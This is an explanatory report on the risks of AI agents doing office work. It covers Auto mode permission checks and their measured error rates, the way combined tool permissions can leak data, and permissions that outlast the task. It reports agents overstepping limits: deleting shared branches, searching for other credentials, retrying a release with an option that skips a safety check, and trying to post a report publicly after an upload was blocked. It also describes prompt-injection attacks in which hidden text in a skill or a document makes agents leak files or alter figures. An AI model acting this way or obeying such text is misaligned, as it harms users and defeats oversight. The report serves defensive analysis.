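The researchers built 500 such scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times, with no permission check in place. Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the user consented to. On one set of these pairs, Claude Code overreached in 0.0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. Qu and colleagues warn test designers that an agent that is told the limits no longer needs to infer them. The result is good news for users such as the office manager, who can easily add "Don't change anything in the accounts" to her request, although she can only rule out what she thinks of.

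The rate also depended on the agent product around the model, ranging from 1.1% to 27.7% with Sonnet 4.6. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing.

### Cases of overreach

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's version history). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

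In both cases the request was vague and the agent filled in the missing details itself. In other cases the agent tried to get around an obstacle. When a login failed partway through a task, an agent searched settings and configuration files for other credentials. It could read those files, but the credentials might have been meant for a different task. After a safety check stopped a software release, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic later described a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked that attempt.

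In these cases, the agent exceeded what the user allowed because it could change its plan. In the invoice job, for example, the accounting login might expire after the twentieth lookup. If the attached folder also held a spreadsheet with the finance director's password, Claude could finish the job by logging in with that password.

Anthropic distinguishes this kind of excessive initiative from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. Both are overreach as defined here, because the user didn't authorise the action in either case.

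The best-known loss in Cowork looks more like a mistake. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. By his account, quoted in NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of her photographs while renaming things. The photographs weren't in the computer's Trash because Cowork had deleted them with a command. Apple support pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he restored the photographs.

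Futurism quotes Claude's explanation, from Davidov's screenshot, that its script had deleted what it "thought was a separate empty folder". A model writes such an explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what went wrong. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records the case as an allegation. If the explanation is right, reviewing the command might not have prevented the deletion, because the reviewer would also have needed to know that the folder wasn't empty.

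### Which actions the check reviews

In Cowork, Auto mode covers connectors (except tools that the user's settings exempt), plugins, the built-in browser, Claude in Chrome and some other actions, such as fetching websites. When Claude works in a browser or on the user's screen, Auto mode's check can also see the latest screenshot. Anthropic can keep that screenshot in its record of the check, so users have another reason to close sensitive files, such as a salary spreadsheet, before starting.

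Cowork's help page gives data exfiltration and prompt injection as examples of what the check looks for. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the check blocks anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval apply before the check.

Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without the automated check. Anthropic justifies the exemption for edits by noting that programmers can review them through version control. Cowork's list of covered actions doesn't include changes to files in an attached folder. If Cowork treats these changes as Claude Code does, Claude could overwrite a spreadsheet without a prompt or a check, which is another reason to attach copies.

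### What happens after a block

When the automated review blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the permission prompts return. Anthropic set the limit in Claude Code at three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If a program started the session and there is nobody to ask, Claude Code ends the session instead. Cowork's help page doesn't specify how many blocks bring the prompts back.

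It is sensible for an agent to look for another way when the check has blocked something harmless. But several recorded cases of overreach also began with an agent working around an obstacle. With each refusal, Anthropic therefore instructs Claude to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Claude may not follow that instruction, so the limit on the number of blocks is the firmer safeguard.

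In Claude Code, Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave Auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic presumably accepted this inconvenience because a mistake would do far more harm.

### How Auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced Auto mode as a research preview, at first only for Team plan users. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in Auto mode on every plan. Sessions started by other programs still began in Manual, as did sessions using the configuration for organisations under the American health privacy law.

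Auto mode then became the default in products beyond programming. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) dated 21 October show that it was on by default, where available, in Claude Science, the company's product for scientific work. The next day, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change was still under way in November, so two users on the same plan might have had different defaults that month.

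### Error rates in Anthropic's own data

A check of this kind can fail by blocking a safe action or by letting a dangerous one through. Anthropic measured the first error on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work in Claude Code. The check blocked 0.4% of them.

To measure the second error, the company collected 52 real cases of overreach from its employees' sessions. The check missed 9 of them, or 17% (95% confidence interval about 9% to 30%). In all 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains only overreach that somebody noticed. If the check also misses the subtle cases that people miss, its real miss rate is higher.

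In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a set of proposed changes. The check treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried changing the check's instructions to correct this, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

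The invoice job presents the same difficulty. If the office manager writes "Sort out the invoices that don't match", a correction to the accounts is related to her request and arguably covered by it. A stricter check would block the correction, but also many actions that other users had meant to allow.

The check did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, missing 5.7% of them. That fits the explanation, since a user's request is less likely to contain anything that looks like permission to send secrets to a stranger.

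### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates above:

| | Number | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 10 | 10 × 83% = about 8 | 10 × 17% = about 2 |
| Safe actions | 9,990 | 9,990 × 0.4% = about 40 | about 9,950 |

The check would stop most dangerous actions, but only about one block in six would involve one. That fraction depends heavily on the assumed share of dangerous actions. If 100 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, about two blocks in three would be justified, but about 17 dangerous actions would get through. The two rates also come from different datasets, so no single set of actions produced this combination of results.

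Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll software company, had included at least one block. It calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". It might be, but needless blocks alone could produce a figure of that size. If the check blocks 0.4% of safe actions, a session with 26 safe actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless block.

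The invoice job needs 76 connector lookups. If Cowork's check made mistakes at the same rate, and independently each time, about one run in four would include a needless block. Usually that would be a minor problem for the office manager, because Claude would try again or ask her.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared Auto mode with manual approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and how clearly the user had asked for the action.

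Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Anthropic found a gap between the two at every level of severity it tested.

These are real sessions, which makes the result more relevant than a staged test, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it and may have been more experienced or doing safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in Auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if the check had prevented nothing. The post doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

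### Tests by outside companies

In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that got past the check. Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again, including with attacks it had withheld from Anthropic.

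Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement was on attacks Anthropic had already seen, so the results on the withheld attacks are more informative. The strengthened check caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of the withheld set, the new miss rate on that set would be roughly 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

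Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection by running each of 72 attacks ten times against each product. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, for example by stealing data or money. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automatic review.

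The results without any automated review put this in perspective:

| Product and models | Attacks that succeeded without a check | Attacks that succeeded with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The test is good evidence about the Claude models, which resisted nearly every attack without the check. That left almost nothing for Anthropic's check to stop, so the test is very weak evidence of how well the check works. OpenAI's check had more attacks left to stop, and it stopped about two-thirds of them.

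Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts by repeating the same 72 attacks, and none succeeded. If all the attempts had been independent, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Counting each attack once raises that limit to about 4%.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so no tested model faced attacks adapted specifically to it. A determined attacker would adapt attacks to the target model, and doing so made a large difference for Opus 4.7 on the earlier benchmark. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, so Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying models. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had since released a new version of its automatic review, which could change the comparison.

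Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *Shall We Approve?*, an academic comparison that Anthropic didn't commission. They tested several approval systems on 682 programming tasks in which a careless agent would cause harm. With Auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval. The share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% with no approval to 44.0% with Auto mode.

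These figures don't measure the check that Anthropic's customers use. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's permission system with other companies' models as both the agent and the reviewer, and they ran the agent without approval in different software. But they identify a weakness that a better model wouldn't fully remove. A command may start a program whose effects don't appear in the command, much as the name of Davidov's folder presumably didn't show its contents. In a second set of tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool with harmful behaviour hidden inside it. Of these tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with Auto mode and 71.6% without approval.

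### How far the results apply to office work

Nearly all of these figures come from Claude Code, and Anthropic states that its data are specific to that product. It says it used the findings to strengthen Auto mode in all its products, but it has published no comparable error rates for Cowork.

The rates could be better or worse in office work. It involves fewer commands that can destroy a whole system, and the recipient of a message is easier to check than the effects of a program. But a harmful action in an office often looks like an ordinary one. Deleting a live database stands out in almost any session, while changing £1,480 to £1,840 looks like a routine edit in an accounting tool. To recognise the change as overreach, the check has to interpret the office manager's request correctly, and most of the examined misses in Claude Code occurred at that step.

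Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. The study of paid testers suggests that few people who review commands do so carefully, but an office manager who reads one message to her own team before it goes out may still do so.

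Anthropic's staff have sounded more confident than that in public. At a conference in July, Cat Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", as Willison (2026) reported. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. In one of his examples, the instructions for an outside software package tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as a normal part of the setup. He isn't sure how any version of Auto mode could protect against that, because each step looks like routine work.

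Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had found the weakness behind Cowork's January file theft, claimed to have bypassed the check in 80% of his attempts. The claim concerns a single attack on Claude Code, so it doesn't give a general failure rate. But it shows that a test in which no attack from a fixed set succeeds is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who is free to look for a new one.

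Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if triggered in the wrong way. For the invoice job, blocking the accounting connector's write tools would partly achieve this, regardless of how the check interprets "Sort out the invoices".

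## Several systems at once: harm from permissions that are safe one by one

Blocking the accounting connector's write tools stops Claude from using them to change the accounts, but Claude can still read a figure there and post it in Slack. That requires a read tool in the accounting connector and a write tool in the Slack connector, and the office manager wants both on.

Suppose an accounting entry records a discount that a supplier gave in confidence, and a rival supplier's employee is a guest in the team's Slack channel. The accounting service confirms that the office manager may read the entry, and Slack confirms that she may post in the channel. Neither service has a rule about copying the discount from one to the other, and neither could enforce one, because the accounting service has no record of what happens to an entry after returning it, and the text that reaches Slack carries no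 record of its source.

The agent's own controls follow the same pattern, because they apply to tools. The office manager can decide whether the agent may look up entries and whether it may post messages. If she allows both, those settings can't stop the agent from posting what it found in the entries.

This is the *composition problem*, in which permissions that are acceptable one at a time can together allow a sequence of calls that the user would refuse if she saw it whole. It can happen without an attacker. If the office manager asks why an invoice and an entry differ by £360, the model might quote the confidential discount because it explains the difference. Unlike a confused deputy, which uses its authority for the wrong person, the agent may be working for the right person throughout.

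### Counting the flows

A *flow* here is a service the agent reads from paired with a service it writes to. Suppose the office manager has connected five services that the agent can both read and write: the invoice folder, the mailbox, the accounts, Slack and a supplier's portal in the browser. Any of them can be the source and any can be the destination, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 flows. Five of these stay within one service, as when the agent quotes one email in another, and the other 20 run between services.

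If she adds a customer database as a sixth service, data can flow in both directions between it and each of the other five. One more consent therefore adds 10 cross-service flows. The consent screen describes what the agent may do in the database and need not mention the other five services. In general, *n* services have *n*(*n* − 1) flows between them. With ten services, she would have 20 permissions to think about (read and write for each) but 90 cross-service flows.

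These numbers show how many flows there are to check, and most of those flows are harmless. Copying an order number from the mailbox into the accounts, for example, is the kind of work people want an agent for. But the count is also too low in some ways. Slack counts as one destination, although a private message to a colleague and a post in a channel with guests reach very different people. Flows within one service aren't counted, yet they can be the most harmful, since a stranger's email might lead the agent to forward someone else's email to that stranger.

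The count is most useful for deciding which tools to switch off. The number of flows equals the number of services the agent can read multiplied by the number it can write to. Blocking the write tools in every service except Slack leaves five flows and cuts those between services from 20 to four. The invoice job still works, because it only needs to write one Slack message.

### The invoice job, call by call

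Now suppose the office manager runs the job in Claude, with the folder attached and connectors for Microsoft 365, the accounts and Slack. The table leaves out Anthropic's servers, which process everything Claude reads.

| Call | Where an outsider's text may enter | Where data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| List the folder | File names that suppliers chose | – |
| Open each of the 38 invoices | Anywhere in the invoice, including text too pale to see | – |
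| Search the mailbox for each order confirmation | The supplier's email, and any other sender's email that matches the search | – |
| Look up each accounting entry | Reference or memo fields that somebody copied from an invoice | – |
| Search the web for a supplier that has changed its name (if necessary) | Any page in the results | The words of the query reach the search provider |
| Post the summary in Slack | – | Everyone in the channel can read it, including guests |

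At least 76 of the 114 reads, those of the invoices and the order confirmations, return mainly text that outsiders wrote.

The job needs only one way to send data out, but the agent's permissions provide several. When its write tools are on, the Microsoft 365 connector can send email, create calendar events whose descriptions go to every invited guest, and save files in SharePoint folders that the company may share with people outside.

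Suppose the twelfth invoice contains a hidden request for the company's price list. Claude finds the list with the same tool it used for the order confirmations, then emails it to the supplier. The office manager has allowed both tools, and she may read the price list and email the supplier herself, so only an automated check or a confirmation prompt could stop the email.

Only the last call sends anything out, but it is wrong because of the earlier ones, so an approval prompt that shows only the last call can mislead, as it did in the auditor example. In the invoice job, a preview of the Slack message should work fairly well, because the message is short and the office manager knows what she asked for. A preview would work less well for an attachment or a link.

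### Three tests for a dangerous combination

Whether a flow is dangerous depends largely on who wrote the text the agent reads and who receives what it writes. According to the best-known test, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison counts loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click as external communication, because the resulting request can carry data to whoever runs the server.

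Willison notes that makers have usually responded to such attacks by blocking the route the data took out. They can't do this for combinations of tools they didn't build. MCP encourages users to connect tools from different makers, so one company's connector may bring in the stranger's text and another's may send the data away. Sometimes a single connector can do both. Willison describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public reports anyone can file, read private projects and publish proposed changes.

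Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns a similar list into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

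Anthropic gives two conditions for a successful prompt injection in Cowork. Claude must be able to read information from outside the user's *trust boundary*, the set of sources she considers safe and under her control, and it must be able to take actions that could compromise her. Anthropic says attacks become "more difficult" if either condition is missing, but does not say they become impossible.

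The three tests cover different harms:

| Harm | Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two | Anthropic's two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent email the price list to a supplier | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hidden text makes the agent change an amount in the accounts | Not covered, because no data leaves | Covered | Covered |
| Hidden text makes an agent with no private data post nonsense on the company's public page | Not covered | Covered only if the page counts as a sensitive system | Covered |
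| An agent that has read nothing from outsiders posts the confidential discount in front of a guest | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Willison's test is the narrowest because he wrote it about data theft. Anthropic's covers the most kinds of attack, but its breadth makes it harder to act on, since nearly every useful agent reads outside content and can do something harmful. Meta's is easier to apply in an office because it includes guidance for agents that need all three properties. None of the tests covers the last row, overreach with no attacker.

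### An agent that reads only the company mailbox

Suppose an agent can send email and its only source is the company mailbox. The tests are harder to apply to this agent. Anyone who has the address can put text in the mailbox, even though it feels internal.

This agent is dangerous by Willison's test. He calls email a perfect source of untrusted content because an attacker can write to the agent. The mailbox also holds private data, so one connector supplies two parts of the trifecta even with the send tool off. The agent also fails Meta's rule, even if it can only delete or file messages, because those actions change the mailbox.

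Whether Anthropic's conditions are met depends on where the user draws her trust boundary. Anthropic's examples of sources inside it are "your personal files or your company communications". An office manager who takes that literally would put the whole mailbox inside and conclude that the first condition isn't met. But the same help page's example of prompt injection is an attacker's email that arrives among the user's legitimate messages. So the boundary has to depend on who wrote each message, but the connector's settings apply to tools and don't offer that choice.

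Limiting the agent to mail from colleagues would help, but colleagues forward suppliers' emails and files. A document that a colleague produced can also contain an outsider's instructions. *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a demonstration by the researcher Håkon Måløy, which used Copilot in Word, not Copilot Cowork. Hidden instructions in an outside document led Copilot to halve every financial figure in a report it was drafting and to copy the instructions into the report where a reader wouldn't notice them.

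Måløy then started a second drafting session with only the new report attached. Copilot halved the figures again, although every source in that session was an internal file. An agent that reads only internal files would have passed all three tests, unless somebody treated the report as no more trustworthy than the outside document it drew on.

Microsoft blocked the original wording and moved Copilot to a newer model. Måløy still got the same kind of attack to work with altered instructions on 28 July, the day he published and 144 days after he had reported it. The instructions spread only when somebody starts another draft or edit that uses the affected file, and The Hacker News reported no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Måløy advises people to check files that Copilot has written before they reuse them, which is a lot of work in a company where Copilot writes many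 of the documents.

### Where one tool's limit misses another route

Anthropic warns that setting one tool to "Always ask" doesn't block other routes to the same information. Suppose the office manager keeps payroll files in SharePoint and sets the tool that opens them to "Always ask". If somebody once emailed her the payroll spreadsheet, a mailbox search can return it without asking for her approval.

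Anthropic advises setting the other tools to "Always ask" as well, if they have that option. She would first have to know everywhere payroll data has ended up. With the mailbox search on "Always ask", she would again have to approve 38 searches for order confirmations.

Data can also move between applications without anyone asking. When Cowork works with Anthropic's add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint, Claude can pass content between them. In Anthropic's example, Claude analyses figures in Excel and puts a chart into a presentation without the user directing it to. The user probably wants a chart of monthly totals, but if the workbook has a second sheet with salaries, only Claude's judgement keeps them out of the slides. Anthropic advises against working with sensitive information in the add-ins while Cowork is active.

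Sensitivity labels are meant to deal with this because, unlike the permissions on a SharePoint site, they can travel with the content. According to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, a new Word document, PowerPoint presentation or Outlook item that Copilot Cowork creates from a labelled source inherits the label and its protection. If there are several sources, the new item gets the label with the highest priority.

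In the same documentation, Microsoft's list of content that inherits labels omits Excel workbooks and Teams messages. A user can replace an inherited label, or remove it if their company doesn't make labels mandatory. A new item doesn't inherit encryption from a source that is encrypted but unlabelled. Once confidential text reaches Slack, Slack's rules apply to it as they would to any other text.

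When a copy of a file loses its label, other controls that rely on labels can fail too. For example, a data loss prevention rule that looks for labelled files can't catch that copy.

Even an intact label can fail to block access through a particular route. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that Copilot Chat had summarised emails with a confidential label, despite rules that should have prevented it. The bug, which Microsoft identified in January 2026 and then fixed, affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox. Replies in the Sent folder quote incoming mail, so some of the inbox's contents were available there too.

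A more recent case is ReLeak, a set of three related flaws in Microsoft Copilot that Fadilpašić (2026) reported in December in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. A safeguard that worked in the browser didn't apply in Teams or in Microsoft's file services. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, but the next safeguard will also have to cover every place where Copilot's output can appear.

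### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

The clearest documented case of the composition problem in a cowork-style agent dates from May 2026, when Copilot Cowork was still in preview. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user adds a skill she found online. Later she asks Cowork to review what she worked on that week, and Cowork loads the skill, which contains hidden instructions from an attacker. Cowork follows them, collecting download links for her recent files and putting the links in a Teams message to her. When she opens the message, Teams loads part of it from the attacker's server, and the request it sends includes the links. The attacker can then download the files.

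Cowork never asked for approval. Each step was harmless on its own, or at least looked harmless:

- **Reading the skill and the files.** Cowork exists to read what its user can read, and she had added the skill herself.
- **Getting a download link.** The user had the right to download these files. The link saves a sign-in, because it works for anyone who opens it.
- **Sending the message.** Microsoft's April documentation stated that Cowork asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams. When the only recipient was the user, PromptArmor found, Cowork sent the message at once, and she had no setting to change this.
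- **Opening the message.** People open their own messages without a second thought, and mail and chat programs routinely load images from other servers.

Microsoft presumably made the exception because a note to oneself shouldn't reveal anything to anyone else. Asking for approval every time would also spoil features such as a daily briefing. The designers of the approval rule considered who would receive the text of a message, but the leak occurred because Teams and Outlook can also send a request to a stranger's server when they display it.

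PromptArmor also argues that the agent's capabilities are benign in isolation and that the risk comes from the properties of the systems they connect to. This agent had all three properties in Meta's rule, so it needed supervision to be acceptable. Microsoft's approval prompts provided that supervision, but they didn't cover one kind of outgoing message, and that gap was enough to allow harm.

Microsoft described the approval rule in softer terms on a training page from May, where it wrote that such actions "typically pause for approval". An administrator who had read only the April sentence would not have known that the safeguard had an exception.

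The user had little chance of noticing the problem while Cowork was working. She could click on the Teams message in the list of Cowork's actions, but Cowork didn't show the message's contents there.

The theft was worse with a more capable model. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, then repeated the attack with Opus 4.7 alone. Opus searched more thoroughly for the week's documents, which is normally desirable, but it also leaked more of them.

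PromptArmor published the attack as a risk in the product's design, and its account records no response from Microsoft about the messages. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw, in the sandbox's network restrictions. PromptArmor reported that flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw. This isn't evidence that Microsoft changed the rule for messages to oneself.

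Commenting on the disclosure on 26 May, Willison (2026) said that stopping agents from helping attackers steal data remains the biggest challenge in designing them. His trifecta fits this case well, but a user checking her tools for ways data could leave would probably not have counted a message to herself.

### How much the tests measure

The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but with so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere above about 55% (at 95% confidence). Only 5 of the skill's 81 lines were malicious. The wording of the user's request made no difference as long as Cowork loaded the skill. PromptArmor chose which attack to test, and the trials don't measure how often real users encounter such a skill.

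According to its June reference page, Microsoft tested whether Copilot Cowork completes tasks that span several applications, and whether someone could manipulate it into emailing unintended recipients or acting without proper approval. Microsoft gives no results for either test. A test for unintended recipients could also have missed the PromptArmor attack, because the recipient was the user.

Academic benchmarks offer larger samples, although the best-known one, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), is old by the standards of these products. *AgentDojo* puts an agent in one of four simulated settings. The office setting combines email, a calendar and a file store, and the others cover banking, travel and a Slack workspace. The researchers wrote 97 ordinary tasks and planted attackers' instructions in the data the agent would read. They paired each task with each attack in its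 setting, which produced 629 test cases, and measured whether the agent completed its task and whether it carried out the attacker's instructions.

That design suits the composition problem, because the malicious text often arrives through one tool and the harm happens through another. But the published success rates are for models from 2024, and the benchmark doesn't vary the number of services while keeping everything else the same. The flow count gives a reason to expect that a sixth connector adds risk, but measuring how much would require running the same task and the same attack with five services and then with six.

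### Splitting the job, and the price of doing so

The office manager could split the work between two sessions instead of giving one session access to all four services. The first would do the matching, with permission to read the folder, the mailbox and the accounts but to write only one comparison file in the folder. The second would read that file and post in Slack. A single session that can read and write in all four services allows 12 cross-service flows. Splitting the work leaves three: from the mailbox to the folder, from the accounts to the folder, and from the folder to Slack.

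The split makes a real difference if she also turns off web search and the other ways to send data out in the first session. Claude then can't send anything out directly while it reads the suppliers' text, and it can't search the mailbox while it posts. Data from the mailbox can still reach Slack, but only through a file that she can check first.

Hidden instructions could pass through the same file, as they did in Måløy's demonstration. To prevent that, she could restrict the file to an invoice number and two amounts for each supplier. A table of 38 rows leaves little room for a hidden sentence, and she can read it in a couple of minutes. She would also have to turn off Claude's memory before starting the second session, because cloud sessions can draw on memory from earlier work.

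This has a drawback for the invoice that doesn't match. A table of amounts can show that £1,840 and £1,480 differ, but explaining why requires text. The office manager can add a column for comments, which again gives hidden instructions a way in, or she can look up the reason herself.

Some jobs can't be split this way because combining services is their whole purpose. Microsoft gives the example of researching a topic, creating a document and emailing it to stakeholders. If the research covers both the web and the company's own files, the request combines untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. The only sensible place to divide it is just before the email is sent, so that a person can read the document first.

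Administrators face the same choice for a whole company. In its May guide, PromptArmor ranks Copilot Cowork's plugin settings by how much risk a company will accept. The most permissive setting leaves every plugin available, the middle one blocks plugins that write to outside services, and the strictest blocks all plugins. The middle setting seems sensible for a company whose staff mostly want summaries and drafts, but it would also rule out turning approved spreadsheet rows into accounting records, a use Microsoft advertised in November.

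Closing a single route can also make ordinary work harder. To stop Copilot Cowork from obtaining download links, PromptArmor recommends that administrators block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. People can then open the files only in a browser, not in the Word and Excel applications, and they can't print them or keep a synchronised copy. These limits apply to everyone who uses the site, including people who never use the agent.

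Willison concludes that users who combine tools should avoid the lethal trifecta altogether. He distrusts products that promise to detect attacks, because a filter that catches 95% of them still lets a persistent attacker through. Avoiding the trifecta is good advice for a company with secrets that somebody is actively trying to steal. If followed strictly, it would also stop the office manager from letting an agent post in Slack if that agent reads her mailbox and suppliers' invoices.

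For a job this small, she could instead turn off every write tool in the connectors, have the agent write the comparison, then read it and paste it into Slack herself. That takes about a minute each month. Someone whose agent answers 30 customers a day would have to do this 30 times a day, and would soon be tempted to turn the send tool back on.

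## Access that outlasts the task: schedules, memory, plugins and sub-agents

Someone who turns on a message-sending tool for one job will probably leave it on. Three months later the agent can still use it, perhaps while the user is asleep, for work she hadn't thought of when she gave permission. Programmers call a similar fault *time of check to time of use*, in which a program checks that something is safe, then acts on that result after the situation has changed. The gap is often a fraction of a second in ordinary software, but with an agent it can be months.

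### Tokens, folders and saved answers

A grant extends to emails and files created after the user approves it. The token that let Claude find October's order confirmations also covers every email that arrives in November, and Anthropic can renew the token without asking the office manager. If she attaches her invoice folder and later saves a salary review there, the old grant covers that file too.

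Saved permission answers go out of date in the same way. "Always allow" for Slack's posting tool may be harmless while only colleagues read the channel. If a supplier's employee later joins as a guest, the setting in Claude stays the same, so Claude can still post without asking even though an outsider can now read the messages.

How long an approval lasts varies by product and option. "Don't ask again" in Copilot Cowork ends with the conversation, according to Microsoft, whereas "Always allow" for a Copilot connector tool carries over to later tasks. Claude also saves "Always allow", but on Team and Enterprise plans the saved answer doesn't apply to write tools in Cowork by default, so members approve those tools again in each task.

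Under that default, Cowork exempts a read tool from approval only if its connector labels it as read-only, and most custom connectors don't label their tools. Staff at a company that built its own accounting connector may therefore have to approve plain lookups in every task, which gives an administrator a reason to turn the protection off.

### Scheduled tasks

Suppose the office manager gets tired of starting the invoice job herself and schedules it. As Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* explains, Cowork saves her prompt and runs it each time as a new session, with the same connectors, skills and plugins as any other task. The form for setting up a task by hand offers hourly, daily, weekday and weekly runs, but no monthly ones. If she picks Mondays, the job runs 52 times a year instead of 12. (Mistral's *Schedule tasks* does list a monthly option for that company's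 agent.)

The task runs on Anthropic's servers, even when her laptop is off. If she chooses a folder on the laptop for the task, the task runs only while the computer is awake and the desktop app is open. She could avoid that limit by keeping the invoices in SharePoint, where the Microsoft 365 connector can reach them. Closing the laptop is her quickest way to cut off access to local files, but it wouldn't stop the task from reading the invoices in SharePoint.

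On individual plans, Anthropic automatically moved scheduled tasks that users had created on their computers to the cloud. A task set up in the spring, which the user expected to run only while the laptop was open, may now run at night. Anthropic also says that existing scheduled tasks keep their mode if an administrator later changes the default for new tasks from Auto to the stricter Manual.

Now suppose she has set Slack's posting tool to "Always ask". On Monday morning the run tries to post the summary, and nobody is there to approve it. The task may wait for her or finish without posting. Neither outcome does any harm, but the team doesn't get its summary on time.

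Anthropic lets her avoid this by setting the task to Manual mode and choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks. This is narrower than "Always allow" because it applies to only one task. But if she chooses it on the first of 52 runs, she also approves 51 messages that Claude hasn't written yet, to whoever is in the channel on each of those Mondays. Her approval of those messages meets only one of the conditions for real consent, that she was free to refuse. Microsoft describes a similar option for Copilot Cowork, where a user may give approvals while setting up a schedule so that later runs need nobody present.

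A scheduled task may also have more tools than it needs. According to Anthropic, in April 2026 a new scheduled task in Claude Code included all the user's connectors unless she removed some. Cowork's tasks can use any connectors the user has set up. If she connects a customer database in March for another purpose, the Monday invoice run can presumably query it too.

Anthropic advises users to start with low-risk jobs such as summaries, and not to schedule tasks that use sensitive files, send messages or make purchases. It enforces at least one such limit itself, by blocking scheduled tasks from using accounts linked through Claude's Personal Finance feature, but leaves the rest to the user. The office manager could follow most of the advice if she scheduled only the matching and posted the summary herself.

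### Memory and standing instructions

A cloud session in Cowork both uses Claude's memory and adds to it, so information from a task carries over into chat. The user can't turn memory off for a task after sending its first message. Projects, which group related tasks, have their own memory.

Written instructions also outlast the task. Global instructions apply to every session, and folder instructions apply whenever the user selects that folder. Anthropic notes that Claude can update folder instructions on its own during a session, so text Claude writes in one session may guide it in later ones.

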